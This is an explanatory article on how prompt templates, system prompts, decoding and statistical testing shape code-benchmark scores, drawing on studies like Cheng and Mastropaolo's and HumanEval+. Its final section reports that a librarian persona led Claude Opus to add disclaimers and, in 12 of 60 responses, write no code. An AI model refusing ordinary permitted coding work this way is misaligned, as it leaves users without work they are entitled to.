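# How Prompt Wording Changes the Measured Performance of Code-Generating Language Models

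## What does a code benchmark measure, and what does the model read before it answers?

A code-generating language model takes text and produces source code one token, or small piece of text, at a time. Researchers and companies compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of programming tasks with automatic tests that check whether a solution works. The result is usually a single percentage, and people tend to quote it as if it depended only on the model.

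Whoever runs the benchmark inserts each task into a fixed text, the prompt template, before the model reads it. They may also add a system prompt, a message placed before the user's message that sets general behaviour for the whole conversation. They can add instructions, requests for an explanation, worked examples and format rules too. All this text around the bare task is called prompt scaffolding. Prompt sensitivity is how much a score varies when the template changes but the task and model stay the same. Following one task all the way to its score is the easiest way to see where that variation can enter.

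### From problem to score

HumanEval is one of the oldest and most widely used code benchmarks. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) released it with Codex, an early OpenAI code model, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They wrote its 164 Python problems by hand because solutions to many existing exercises are already in the public repositories that models train on. Each problem has a function signature (the line with the function's name and inputs), a docstring (a plain-English description inside the function, often with examples), a reference solution and unit tests. A unit test calls the function with a particular input and compares the output with the right answer.

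Problem 58 is about two lists. Slightly shortened, it looks like this:

```python
def common(l1: list, l2: list):
    """Return sorted unique common elements for two lists.
    >>> common([5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2])
    [2, 3]
    """
```

The model gets this text but not the tests. Chen and colleagues gave Codex the header, signature and docstring and let it continue. It would otherwise have kept writing more functions, so they stopped it when a new line began with a word such as `def`, `class` or `print`.

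Chat models need more text around the problem. The harness is the software that feeds tasks to a model, sets limits and tools, and collects its output. It puts the problem into the template, perhaps after a line like "Complete this Python function", and uses the result as the user's message. Any system prompt goes before that message. The chat format then joins everything into one long string, with special markers where each message starts and ends. The model reads only this string, in which only the markers and the wording separate the task from the text around it.

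The model now generates tokens until it produces an end marker or reaches a token limit set by the harness. A function cut off at the limit will usually not run. Chat models often surround code with prose, so the harness has to extract the code from the answer, and a faulty extractor can fail a correct function. Finally, the harness runs the function against the unit tests inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a bad program from damaging the host machine. The problem counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score does not reflect the quality of the explanation or the readability of the code.

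The score measures whether the code behaves correctly on the inputs in the tests, which can miss bugs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows a ChatGPT solution to problem 58 that sorts the elements common to two lists and then puts them in a set, a Python structure that does not preserve order. Python happens to return small numbers like 2, 3 and 4 from a set in ascending order, and the solution passed all the original tests. It failed when Liu and colleagues used the list [6, 8, 1] for both inputs.

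### One problem, four prompts

The table below shows problem 58 in four prompts. Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026) tested five system prompts in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, and all five open with the sentence about a skilled code generator.

| Prompt | What the model reads | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bare task | The signature and docstring as printed above | Nothing; this is the baseline |
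| General system prompt added | "You are a highly skilled code generator." Then the same signature and docstring | The model gets a role. The correct function stays the same |
| Explanation requested | The same signature and docstring, then "Explain your approach, then write the function." | The answer contains prose as well as code. The correct function stays the same |
| Requirement removed | The same signature, with the docstring "Return unique common elements for two lists." and no example | The description no longer mentions sorting. The tests still check for it |

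A function that solves the bare task also solves it under the system prompt and under the request for an explanation. If the score changes with either addition, the model wrote different code for the same task, the harness handled the answer differently, or the change is due to chance. When a requirement is removed from the description, however, a function that returns [3, 2] fits the description but still fails the test, so a lower score may reflect a mismatch between description and tests more than a loss of programming skill. This gap is called under-specification, which means that the task description omits a requirement the solution must meet. Liu and colleagues point out that even unedited benchmarks contain such gaps, and that vague docstrings can make capable models look incapable.

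Removing a word does not always remove the requirement, though. If the experimenter deletes "sorted" but keeps the example, a careful reader can still work out that the function sorts, because 3 comes before 2 in both input lists and the output is [2, 3]. Whether a deletion changes the task depends on the rest of the prompt, so someone has to check each problem individually. System prompts can also change the task by adding requirements. Cheng and Mastropaolo's longer versions tell the model to handle invalid inputs with exceptions, which goes well beyond setting a role or tone.

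### One attempt or many

Code benchmarks usually report pass@1, the share of problems for which the model's single attempt passes the unit tests. This score averages over problems that vary widely in difficulty. Chen and colleagues show three that Codex solves in a single attempt with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

Pass@k generalises this to the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. Simply making k attempts and looking gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues generate a larger number n of samples per problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

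pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and then average over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k samples out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to pick k samples that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random pick of k contains no correct solution.

If two of five samples are correct, the formula for k = 1 gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, the share of correct samples. For k = 2, three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.4)² gives 0.64, which is too low because the calculation in effect allows the same failed sample to be drawn twice. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased, whereas their estimator is right on average.

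The score depends heavily on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Chen and colleagues found that Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. The second figure applies only when someone already has the tests and can pick out the attempt that works, which a programmer using autocomplete normally cannot do.

### How the model picks its words

At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. In sampling, the software divides the model's raw scores by a setting called temperature before turning them into probabilities. Temperatures near 0 come close to greedy decoding, 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and higher values make them more even. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature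 was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety helps when only one of many attempts has to succeed.

Two pass@1 scores for the same model can therefore differ because of decoding. Liu and colleagues measured pass@1 on the original HumanEval with greedy decoding and with 200 random samples per problem at the best of four temperatures. WizardCoder-CodeLlama, an open model, scored 73.2% with greedy decoding and 61.6% with sampling. ChatGPT scored 73.2% and 69.4%, and Phind-CodeLlama's two scores were practically equal. WizardCoder-CodeLlama's gap of nearly 12 points is larger than many of the prompt effects that researchers look for, so a comparison of prompts is informative only if the decoding settings stay fixed.

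Many prompt experiments, including *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), use greedy decoding with one sample per problem. This should remove chance from the generation step, but in practice it may not. *PromptResponse* (Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz, 2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on non-coding tasks varied by up to 15% between runs under supposedly deterministic settings. Thureck and colleagues kept the default settings and ran every HumanEval prompt ten times.

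### Base models, chat models and worked examples

The effect of a sentence in the prompt also depends on how the model was trained. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it treats "You are a highly skilled code generator" as the start of a document and produces a plausible continuation. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow requests, usually in a chat format, and has learned to treat the same sentence as an instruction.

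This is one reason why early experiments relied on few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples before the new task so that the model can continue the pattern. Zero-shot prompting leaves the examples out. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, gave pretrained models several solved problems followed by an unsolved one in the same layout. With 80 samples per problem, their largest model found solutions to 59.6% of the tasks without further training. Instruction-tuned models can work zero-shot, and whether examples still help them has to be tested. Cheng and Mastropaolo test both zero-shot prompts and few-shot prompts with three examples.

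### The benchmarks

Liu and colleagues built HumanEval+ from the same 164 problems as HumanEval, with about 80 times as many tests, roughly 764 per problem. They also repaired 18 faulty reference solutions. Under the stricter tests, GPT-4's greedy score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama overtook ChatGPT.

Austin and colleagues introduced MBPP, a set of 974 short Python tasks written by crowdworkers, each with a description of about one sentence and three tests. Unlike HumanEval's, its standard prompt shows the model the tests, which is more or less necessary because the function's name often appears nowhere else. Austin and colleagues also checked a subset by hand and fixed ambiguous descriptions, odd signatures and mismatched tests. On 100 problems that exist in both versions, few-shot performance rose from 63% to 79%. The full 16-point gain can't be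 attributed to wording, since signatures and tests changed too, but it gives an idea of how much a benchmark's defects can lower scores.

*CoderEval* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is closer to everyday programming because it uses 230 Python and 230 Java functions from real open-source projects. Many of these functions depend on code elsewhere in their project, as do more than 70% of functions in popular projects by the paper's count. HumanEval includes no such functions. Each *CoderEval* task has two descriptions, the original docstring and one by an experienced engineer, so the benchmark is useful for studying wording. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) addresses contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data, by adding new problems over time.

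SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro test models on whole repositories. The model works as an agent, and the harness lets it take actions such as searching files and running commands in a loop until it submits a code change. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real GitHub issues in Python projects. The agent sees the issue text and the repository, and its change must pass hidden tests for the fix and regression tests that check that nothing else broke. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) collects 1,865 harder problems from 41 repositories, some of which would take a professional hours or days. Widely used models scored below 45% when the benchmark came out.

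### Where the ceiling hides the prompt

A prompt can only raise the score on problems that the model would otherwise fail, and some of these benchmarks have few such problems left. İşcan (2026), in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on HumanEval+ without a system prompt and with three different ones. All four scores fell between 95.1% and 96.9%. İşcan had decided in advance to count a gain of five points as success, but from a baseline of 95.1% that would have required a score slightly above 100%. On a very small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, the same three prompts raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by about 20 points. The two measures differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but we can learn very little from a null result on the stronger model.

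SWE-bench Verified is also near its ceiling. Claude Opus 5 leads Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard of September 2026 with 97.0%, and Vals AI has stopped running new models on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, whose name does not appear in the issue text. Yet a model that scores 97% fails only 15 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of those 82. Better guessing may explain some of this. Memory probably explains some too, as OpenAI got every frontier model it probed to reproduce fixes or task details from the benchmark. This is a second problem for prompt research, in addition to the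 ceiling, because a model that remembers the fix will hardly be affected when an experimenter deletes a sentence from the description.

Models still have some room to improve on SWE-bench Pro, though how much depends on who runs the benchmark. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro Leaderboard* for November 2026 gives a top score of 61.5% among models that Scale AI runs in the same harness, and 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5, among results that mostly come from the models' developers. The two lists cover different models, so the harness may not explain the whole gap, but it can change scores a lot. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4-nano scores 37.4% in one harness and 52.1% in another.

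## When is a score difference between two prompts larger than chance?

If a model solves 90% of HumanEval's 164 problems under one prompt and 93% under another, the gap is about five problems. To credit the new wording for that gap, we need to know how large a gap chance could produce if the wording made no difference.

### The error in a single score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of problems that could have been in it. Another draw of the same size would be a little easier or harder and would give a different score. The standard error is the typical size of that deviation. For pass/fail results it is

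SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n the number of problems. At 90% on 164 problems this gives √(0.9 × 0.1 / 164) = 0.023, or 2.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so here it runs from about 85.4% to 94.6%. At a score of 50% the standard error is larger, 3.9 points. Halving it takes four times as many problems.

HumanEval's 164 problems are not a random sample, but anyone who wants to know whether a prompt helps with short Python functions in general still has to allow for the choice of problems.

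If two scores come from separate sets of problems, the standard error of their difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). For two scores near 90%, that is 3.3 points, so the difference must exceed about 6.5 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For scores near 50%, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a threshold of 11 points.

### Same problems, two prompts

Prompt experiments can detect smaller differences than this because they test both prompts on the same problems. A problem that is hard under one prompt is usually hard under the other, so a paired comparison, which compares results problem by problem, cancels much of the luck in the choice of problems. In Wang's HumanEval example, pairing cuts the required gap between two typical models from 11 points to 8, and averaging over many answers per problem cuts it further, to between 2 and 4. Results from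 two prompts on one model should agree more often than results from two different models, so pairing may help even more.

With pass/fail results, the standard paired method is McNemar's test. It ignores every problem that the model solves under both prompts or under neither, since these do not favour either prompt. What remains are the discordant problems, which the model solves under one prompt only. If the prompts are equally good, each discordant problem is a coin toss. Call the number of problems gained under the new prompt g and the number lost l. The test statistic is

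z = (g − l) / √(g + l)

When the prompts are equally good, z falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. The matched odds ratio, g/l, measures how unevenly the discordant problems split between the two prompts.

Prompts with similar total scores can still disagree on many problems. In İşcan's experiment with the very small Qwen model, two of the prompts each solved 56.7% of the problems within eight attempts but disagreed on 24 of them. Because their totals were equal, each prompt must have solved 12 problems that the other did not, so z is exactly zero.

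### A worked example: from 60 problems to 94

A result from Cheng and Mastropaolo illustrates the calculation. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open general-purpose model from OpenAI, write the 230 Java functions in *CoderEval* at temperature 0. Each prompt included three worked examples retrieved for their similarity to the task. Under the shortest system prompt, the model solved 60 problems (26.09%). Under a longer one, which adds rules about the function signature and invalid inputs and asks for private step-by-step reasoning, it solved 94 (40.87%).

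The reported odds ratio is 12.33. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2011) shows that the full table can be rebuilt from the odds ratio, the two scores and the number of pairs. Here g − l must be 34 and g/l must be 12.33, so the whole-number counts are 37 gained and 3 lost. These counts and the rest of the table are inferred from the published figures.

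| | Solved under the longer prompt | Failed under the longer prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved under the short prompt | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Failed under the short prompt | 37 | 133 | 170 |
| Total | 94 | 136 | 230 |

The test statistic is 34/√40 = 5.38, and chance alone would produce a value that extreme less than once in ten million tries. For the size of the effect, the standard error of a paired difference is

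SE = √(g + l − (g − l)² / n) / n = √(40 − 34²/230) / 230 = 0.026

The gain is 14.8 points, with a 95% interval from 9.7 to 19.8. If the two scores had come from separate sets of problems, the interval would have been 6.3 to 23.3.

The odds ratio of 12.33 is easy to misread, because the model solved only about 1.6 times as many problems. The ordinary odds of success (solved against failed) roughly doubled, from 60:170 to 94:136. The odds ratio is also sensitive to small changes, because only three problems were lost. With one more gained and one more lost, the scores would be the same but the ratio would drop to 9.5. Its 95% interval, by Hirji and Fagerland's method, runs from about 4 to 40, so the difference in points is the more useful number.

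The formula for z is an approximation that can be inaccurate when there are few discordant problems. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compare it with an exact version that adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly, and with a "mid-p" version that counts only half the probability of the observed outcome. One of their examples has 161 cancer patients, close to the number of problems in HumanEval. After further treatment, 16 patients newly showed a complete response and 6 no longer did. The approximate test gives p = 0.033, the exact test 0.053 and the mid-p test 0.035, so the result is significant at the 0.05 level under every version except the exact test. Fagerland and colleagues advise against the exact test because it misses too many real differences, and recommend mid-p as a simple alternative. All three versions agree when the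 split is 37 against 3.

A less clear case from the same study is the same model's score in Python without worked examples. It fell from 20.87% (48 problems) under the shortest system prompt to 16.96% (39 problems) under the longest, which also tells the model to cover edge cases. The difference was not significant, but a net loss of nine problems can be significant or not, depending on how many the model lost and gained. If it had lost 10 and gained 1, z would be 2.71 in size, well past the threshold. If it had lost 20 and gained 11, z would be only 1.62. Readers can't recover the actual counts from Cheng and Mastropaolo's table, because it gives odds ratios only for significant differences. Studies that publish the discordant counts let readers calculate z themselves.

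### Many comparisons at once

When prompts have no effect, a 5% threshold still produces a false alarm in one of every twenty comparisons on average, and prompt studies make many comparisons. For just one configuration, GPT-OSS-20B with single attempts at temperature 0, Cheng and Mastropaolo run 24 tests, comparing four longer system prompts with the shortest one in two languages and with three ways of supplying examples. If no prompt had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%.

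The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/24, or about 0.002. Cheng and Mastropaolo use Holm's correction, which offers the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real effects. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/24, the next with 0.05/23, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The rise from 60 to 94 would remain significant under almost any correction. Dividing 0.05 by the number of configurations in the study, 360, would give a threshold of about 0.0001, and the p-value is more than a thousand times smaller.

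A correction for multiple comparisons works only if it covers every comparison the experimenter made, including unpublished ones. If someone tries twenty prompts and publishes one, the correction has to cover all twenty comparisons.

### The same prompt can give different code

*An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that the same prompt does not always give the same code, even with greedy decoding. The reason was still in dispute at that time.

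Rounding causes the problem. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For instance, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. These errors are usually tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two answers diverged after that token.

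Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that the order of additions changes between runs mainly because a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a prompt's score can depend slightly on how many requests other people are sending at the time. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives essentially the same account. Yuan and colleagues instead point to the scheduling of parallel computations on the graphics processor. Thinking Machines argues that this is mostly not the cause, because the same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on the same processor, gives bit-for-bit identical results.

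Hardware and batch size can modestly change scores even with greedy decoding. Yuan and colleagues ran four open models with greedy decoding on the easy problems of *LiveCodeBench*, in twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, the standard deviation of the score across these set-ups was 0.8 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. With 32-bit numbers, it was below 0.4 points. However, different outputs can still get the same score. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature 0 produced 6 to 11 distinct versions of the code per experiment, and all of them were correct.

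Coding agents have more chances to diverge, because each action affects what the model reads next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their agents ten times on SWE-bench Verified under identical conditions. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent, built on the open model Qwen3-32B, scored from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature 0. On one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B in a different harness, also at temperature 0, were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check", and only the second fixed the bug.

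Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, for a typical agent in their data, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each version, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. These numbers account only for variation between runs on a fixed set of tasks. Wang objects to error bars of this kind because they leave out the chance variation that comes from which problems were chosen. Nine runs could therefore establish that a prompt helps on these 500 tasks but provide little evidence about its effect on others.

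McNemar's test on one run per prompt includes run-to-run noise, since problems that flip at random add to both the gains and the losses, but it can't separate those flips from the ones the prompt caused. With repeated runs, the experimenter can separate them by comparing the share of successful runs on each problem instead of a single pass or fail. In an example of Miller's with problem difficulty spread evenly, four answers per problem cut the variance of a score in half. More answers can cut it by at most two thirds in total, because the rest comes from the choice of problems.

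Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute. Miller warns that it can make a model always solve a problem it would otherwise solve 60% of the time, and always fail one it would otherwise solve 40% of the time, so a slight shift in the model's probabilities can flip the result. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 in the same harness.

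### When a difference is not significant

A non-significant result means that the experiment did not distinguish the effect from chance. This can happen even when the effect is real if the experiment has low power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Miller calculates power for a benchmark of 198 questions under plausible assumptions about difficulty. With one answer per question, a paired comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference is at least 13.2 points. Ten answers per question lower this threshold to 7.5 points. Detecting a 3-point difference requires nearly 1,000 questions, even if the answers have no random variation.

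Most code benchmarks in prompt research have between 160 and 500 problems, and many of the effects under study are only a few points. In the Python result above, for example, if the model lost 20 problems and gained 11 (one of several possibilities), the 95% interval for the change would run from a fall of 8.6 points to a rise of 0.8. That interval includes zero, but also a loss that any developer would want to avoid. An experiment can show that a prompt makes no practical difference only if its interval excludes every effect that would matter.

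When the baseline prompt already solves almost every problem in a benchmark, even a very good prompt can fail to show a statistically significant improvement. In İşcan's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the baseline left only eight of 163 problems unsolved. To reach significance on the mid-p test, a new prompt would need to solve at least five of those eight while still solving every problem the baseline solved. If it failed one problem that the baseline solved, it would need to solve seven of the eight. The best prompt solved only three more problems than the baseline, and İşcan does not treat the result as evidence of zero effect.

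## Does a general system prompt make generated code more often correct?

Coding tools usually put a system prompt before the programmer's request, and many of these prompts begin by giving the model a role. *Harness Engineering* (2026) collects the opening lines of eleven coding agents' prompts from their source code. The agent mini-SWE-agent starts with "You are a helpful assistant that can interact with a computer", and Aider with "Act as an expert software developer". *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) lists a missing system message as a code smell, meaning a sign of poor design, and advises programmers always to include one that defines roles, goals and constraints. The benefits it names are mostly consistency and control. A prompt can provide these, for example by keeping answers short and well formatted, without increasing the number of functions that pass their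 tests.

### Five prompts of increasing length

Cheng and Mastropaolo provide the most detailed evidence on correctness. Each of their five system prompts repeats the previous one and adds a rule.

| System prompt | Tokens | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 21 | A role and a one-sentence description of the task |
| Signature | 48 | Keep strictly to the function signature, parameters and output type |
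| Invalid inputs | 69 | Handle invalid inputs and runtime problems, with exceptions where appropriate |
| Private reasoning | 100 | Think step by step before writing code, and keep the reasoning private |
| Edge cases | 117 | Cover enough edge cases "to pass all potential unit tests" |

Cheng and Mastropaolo tested GPT-OSS-20B and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model family specialised in code, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Each model wrote the Java and Python functions in *CoderEval* under three conditions: without examples, with the same three examples for every task, and with three examples similar to the task, which a search tool retrieved from 100,000 pairs of descriptions and code in each language. They scored one attempt at temperature 0, one at temperature 1, and five at temperature 1. The four models, five prompts, three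 conditions, two languages and three ways of scoring made 360 configurations.

Comparing each longer prompt with the basic one gives 48 significance tests per language and condition. Counting the significant results in the published tables shows where the system prompt mattered.

| Examples in the prompt | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 gains, 5 losses | 1 loss |
| Three fixed | 28 gains | 1 gain |
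| Three retrieved | 31 gains | None |

The longer prompts changed the results mostly in Java, and mostly when the prompt also contained examples. Cheng and Mastropaolo's tables show one significant gain in Python, although they write that there were none in any setting. The 1.5B model's score rose from 21.74% to 28.26% under the invalid-inputs prompt, with fixed examples and five attempts.

### Without examples, small effects in both directions

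At temperature 0 and without examples, the 1.5B model solved 32.61% of the Java problems under the basic prompt and 35.65% with the signature rule. Its score fell to 27.39% with the added rule about invalid inputs and stayed at about 27% under the two longest prompts. The 32B model instead improved from 37.39% under the basic prompt to 42.61% under the private-reasoning prompt. For the 7B model and GPT-OSS-20B, the best and worst prompts were less than five points apart, and no difference from the basic prompt was significant. No difference in Python was significant either, although GPT-OSS-20B's scores there ranged from 16.96% to 24.35%.

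The significant results depend on how many comparisons Holm's correction covers. The published odds ratio implies that the 32B model gained 16 problems and lost 4, for a p-value of about 0.007. The 1.5B model's largest decline, with 20 problems lost and 6 gained, has a p-value of about 0.006. Both results pass if the correction covers only the four longer prompts for one model. Cheng and Mastropaolo probably applied it this way, because their tables also mark some differences with p-values above 0.02 as significant. If the correction covered all 16 Java comparisons in this setting, the smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.003, and none of the four results would remain significant.

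However, the effects went in the same directions at temperature 1. The 1.5B model again lost about seven points under the two longest prompts, and the 32B model again scored higher under the three longest prompts than under the basic one. A modest benefit for the large model and a modest harm for the small one are therefore both plausible.

Cheng and Mastropaolo suggest that too many constraints narrow the small model's search for solutions. A simpler explanation may be the rule about invalid inputs, which changes what the function should do. At temperature 0, the whole fall came with this rule. If the model adds an exception where the tests expect an ordinary return value, the function fails even though it follows the system prompt. Ten of the 12 extra problems that the 32B model solved also came with this rule, so a larger model may be better at judging where an exception belongs. No one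 has yet checked this by sorting the failures by cause.

### With examples, the rules mostly repair damage

The large effects appear when examples enter the prompt. These are the 32B model's Java scores at temperature 0:

| System prompt | No examples | Three fixed examples | Three retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 37.39% | 6.96% | 17.83% |
| Signature | 37.39% | 16.96% | 30.43% |
| Invalid inputs | 41.74% | 29.57% | 36.09% |
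| Private reasoning | 42.61% | 22.61% | 34.78% |
| Edge cases | 39.57% | 27.83% | 34.35% |

The fixed examples lowered the score in every row of the table. Under the basic prompt, they cut the number of solved problems from 86 to 16. With the examples still included, the invalid-inputs prompt raised the number to 68, about four times as many, but this was still 18 fewer than the model solved with the basic prompt and no examples.

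The 7B model and GPT-OSS-20B show the same pattern with fixed examples. Under the basic prompt, fixed examples lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score from 39.57% to 14.35%, and its best score with them was 29.57%. In the previous section's worked example, GPT-OSS-20B rose from 60 solved problems to 94 with retrieved examples. Without examples, it solved 91 problems under the basic prompt and 93 under the longer one, so most of the gain of 34 problems only returned the model to its level without examples.

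Repair does not explain all of the results. At temperature 1, GPT-OSS-20B scored 44.78% with the edge-cases prompt and retrieved examples, and 42.61% with the same prompt and no examples. With five attempts, the scores were 53.91% and 48.70%. Good examples and detailed rules may therefore work better together, at least for this model, but the first gap is only five problems and the paper reports no statistical test for either gap.

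Cheng and Mastropaolo think the three examples do so much harm because they introduce conventions that compete with what the larger models have already learned about Java. For instance, a model may copy how the examples name methods or list parameters, so the tests cannot call its function. A rule to keep the given signature would correct this, and it did raise the 32B model's score by 10 points with fixed examples. But the rule about invalid inputs raised the score by nearly 13 more, which a signature problem does not easily explain. The paper does not report how many functions failed to compile under each prompt, which would help settle the question.

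### One Java method under five prompts

Cheng and Mastropaolo closely examine the generated code for only one problem, a Java method called `readFrom`. They picked it because the 32B model, given no examples, solved it with just one of the five prompts.

The method has to copy data from an input stream, such as an open file, into a buffer. In the original project, the buffer is an array of bytes, and the variables `pointer` and `size` track its contents. The model had only the task description, which did not show the rest of the class. Under the basic and signature prompts, it wrote identical code that treats the buffer as a different kind of object, which will not compile with the original class layout. Under the invalid-inputs prompt, it used an array but also set a `position` variable to zero. The private-reasoning prompt produced the same code without that line, and this version passed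 all the tests.

The version that passed reads the stream only once and assumes that all the data is already available, which is not true of many real streams, so careful reasoning is an unlikely explanation for its success. The edge-cases prompt produced a sounder method that keeps reading until the stream ends. That version failed, probably because it guessed a variable name, `readPointer`, that the original class does not use. The example shows that changing the system prompt can flip a result without making the code better, but we can't tell from one hand-picked problem how often this happens.

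### Why Java and not Python?

According to Cheng and Mastropaolo, Java's verbose syntax and explicit types give instructions more places to take effect. They do not test this explanation, and some of their data fits it poorly. When prompts contained no examples, GPT-OSS-20B's scores at temperature 0 varied by 7.4 points across prompts in Python and by only 4.3 in Java.

The gap between the languages appears mainly when the prompt contains examples, and in Python the examples lowered scores only slightly. Under the basic prompt, the 32B model scored 23.91% in Python without examples and 23.04% with the fixed ones, so the longer system prompts had almost no loss to reverse. The Java and Python problems also differ, and the search tool took its examples for each language from a different dataset. A fair test of the effect of language would need the same problems and examples translated into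 both.

### No system prompt at all

Even the basic prompt in Cheng and Mastropaolo's study gives the model a role and describes the task, so the study can't show what happens without a system prompt. Other experiments test models without one, but they are smaller or less direct.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a prompt describing a helpful, polite and honest assistant raised base code models' HumanEval scores and helped more than further training on human preferences. However, the prompt also contained a couple of coding examples and ended with the assistant agreeing to write the function, which makes working code a likely continuation for a base model. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a role description affects a modern chat model.

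*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* makes the most direct comparison. Five OpenAI models wrote the HumanEval+ functions with no system message, as a generic developer, and as a senior Python developer with 15 years of experience. The experiment also varied the output format and the urgency of the request, so the average for each persona covers nine combinations. Across the four GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, these averages differed by no more than 1.7 points:

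| Model | No system message | Generic developer | Senior developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.5% | 78.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 83.1% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.9% | 88.1% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 88.6% | 88.6% |

An average over nine combinations could hide an effect in the plainest one. The paper predicts scores for combined prompts by adding up the separate effects, so we can work back from its predictions to the plain scores for GPT-4o-mini. These are 70.1% with the generic developer persona and 71.3% with the senior one, against 73.8% with no system message. The model solved six and four fewer of the 164 problems with these personas, so there is no sign that the average hid a benefit.

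The fifth model, o3-mini, behaved very differently. It scored 59.8% when the prompt contained only the function to complete, and at least 77% when it contained anything more, even just a persona. The paper attributes this to the model's hidden reasoning, but the gain hardly depended on the content of the extra text, which suggests a simpler explanation. The bare prompt didn't include a request for code, so a sentence about being a developer may have made the request clearer, or changed the layout of the answer so that the harness could find the code. İşcan's very small Qwen model also did much better with any of three system prompts, which suggests that "no system prompt" can be an unusually weak baseline for some models.

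*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, on twelve coding tasks, running each combination of task, model and prompt five times. The experiment was pre-registered, meaning the researchers fixed the main analysis in advance. They compared no persona with a minimalist engineer, a thorough engineer and a research librarian. On Claude Opus, the minimalist engineer persona cut visible output by 30% and the thorough engineer persona increased it, but neither made the code more often correct. Average correctness was already 0.92 without a persona, which left little room for improvement.

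The librarian role lowered Claude Opus's average correctness to 0.67. In 55 of 60 responses the model added a disclaimer in the librarian's voice, and in 12 it wrote no code at all. If those 12 responses scored zero, they account for roughly three quarters of the drop. GPT-5.5 did neither in the 59 responses that were not cut off. An unsuitable role seems able to lower correctness more than a suitable one raises it, but Salomon and colleagues found the librarian effect in an exploratory analysis after the fact, so it needs to be replicated.

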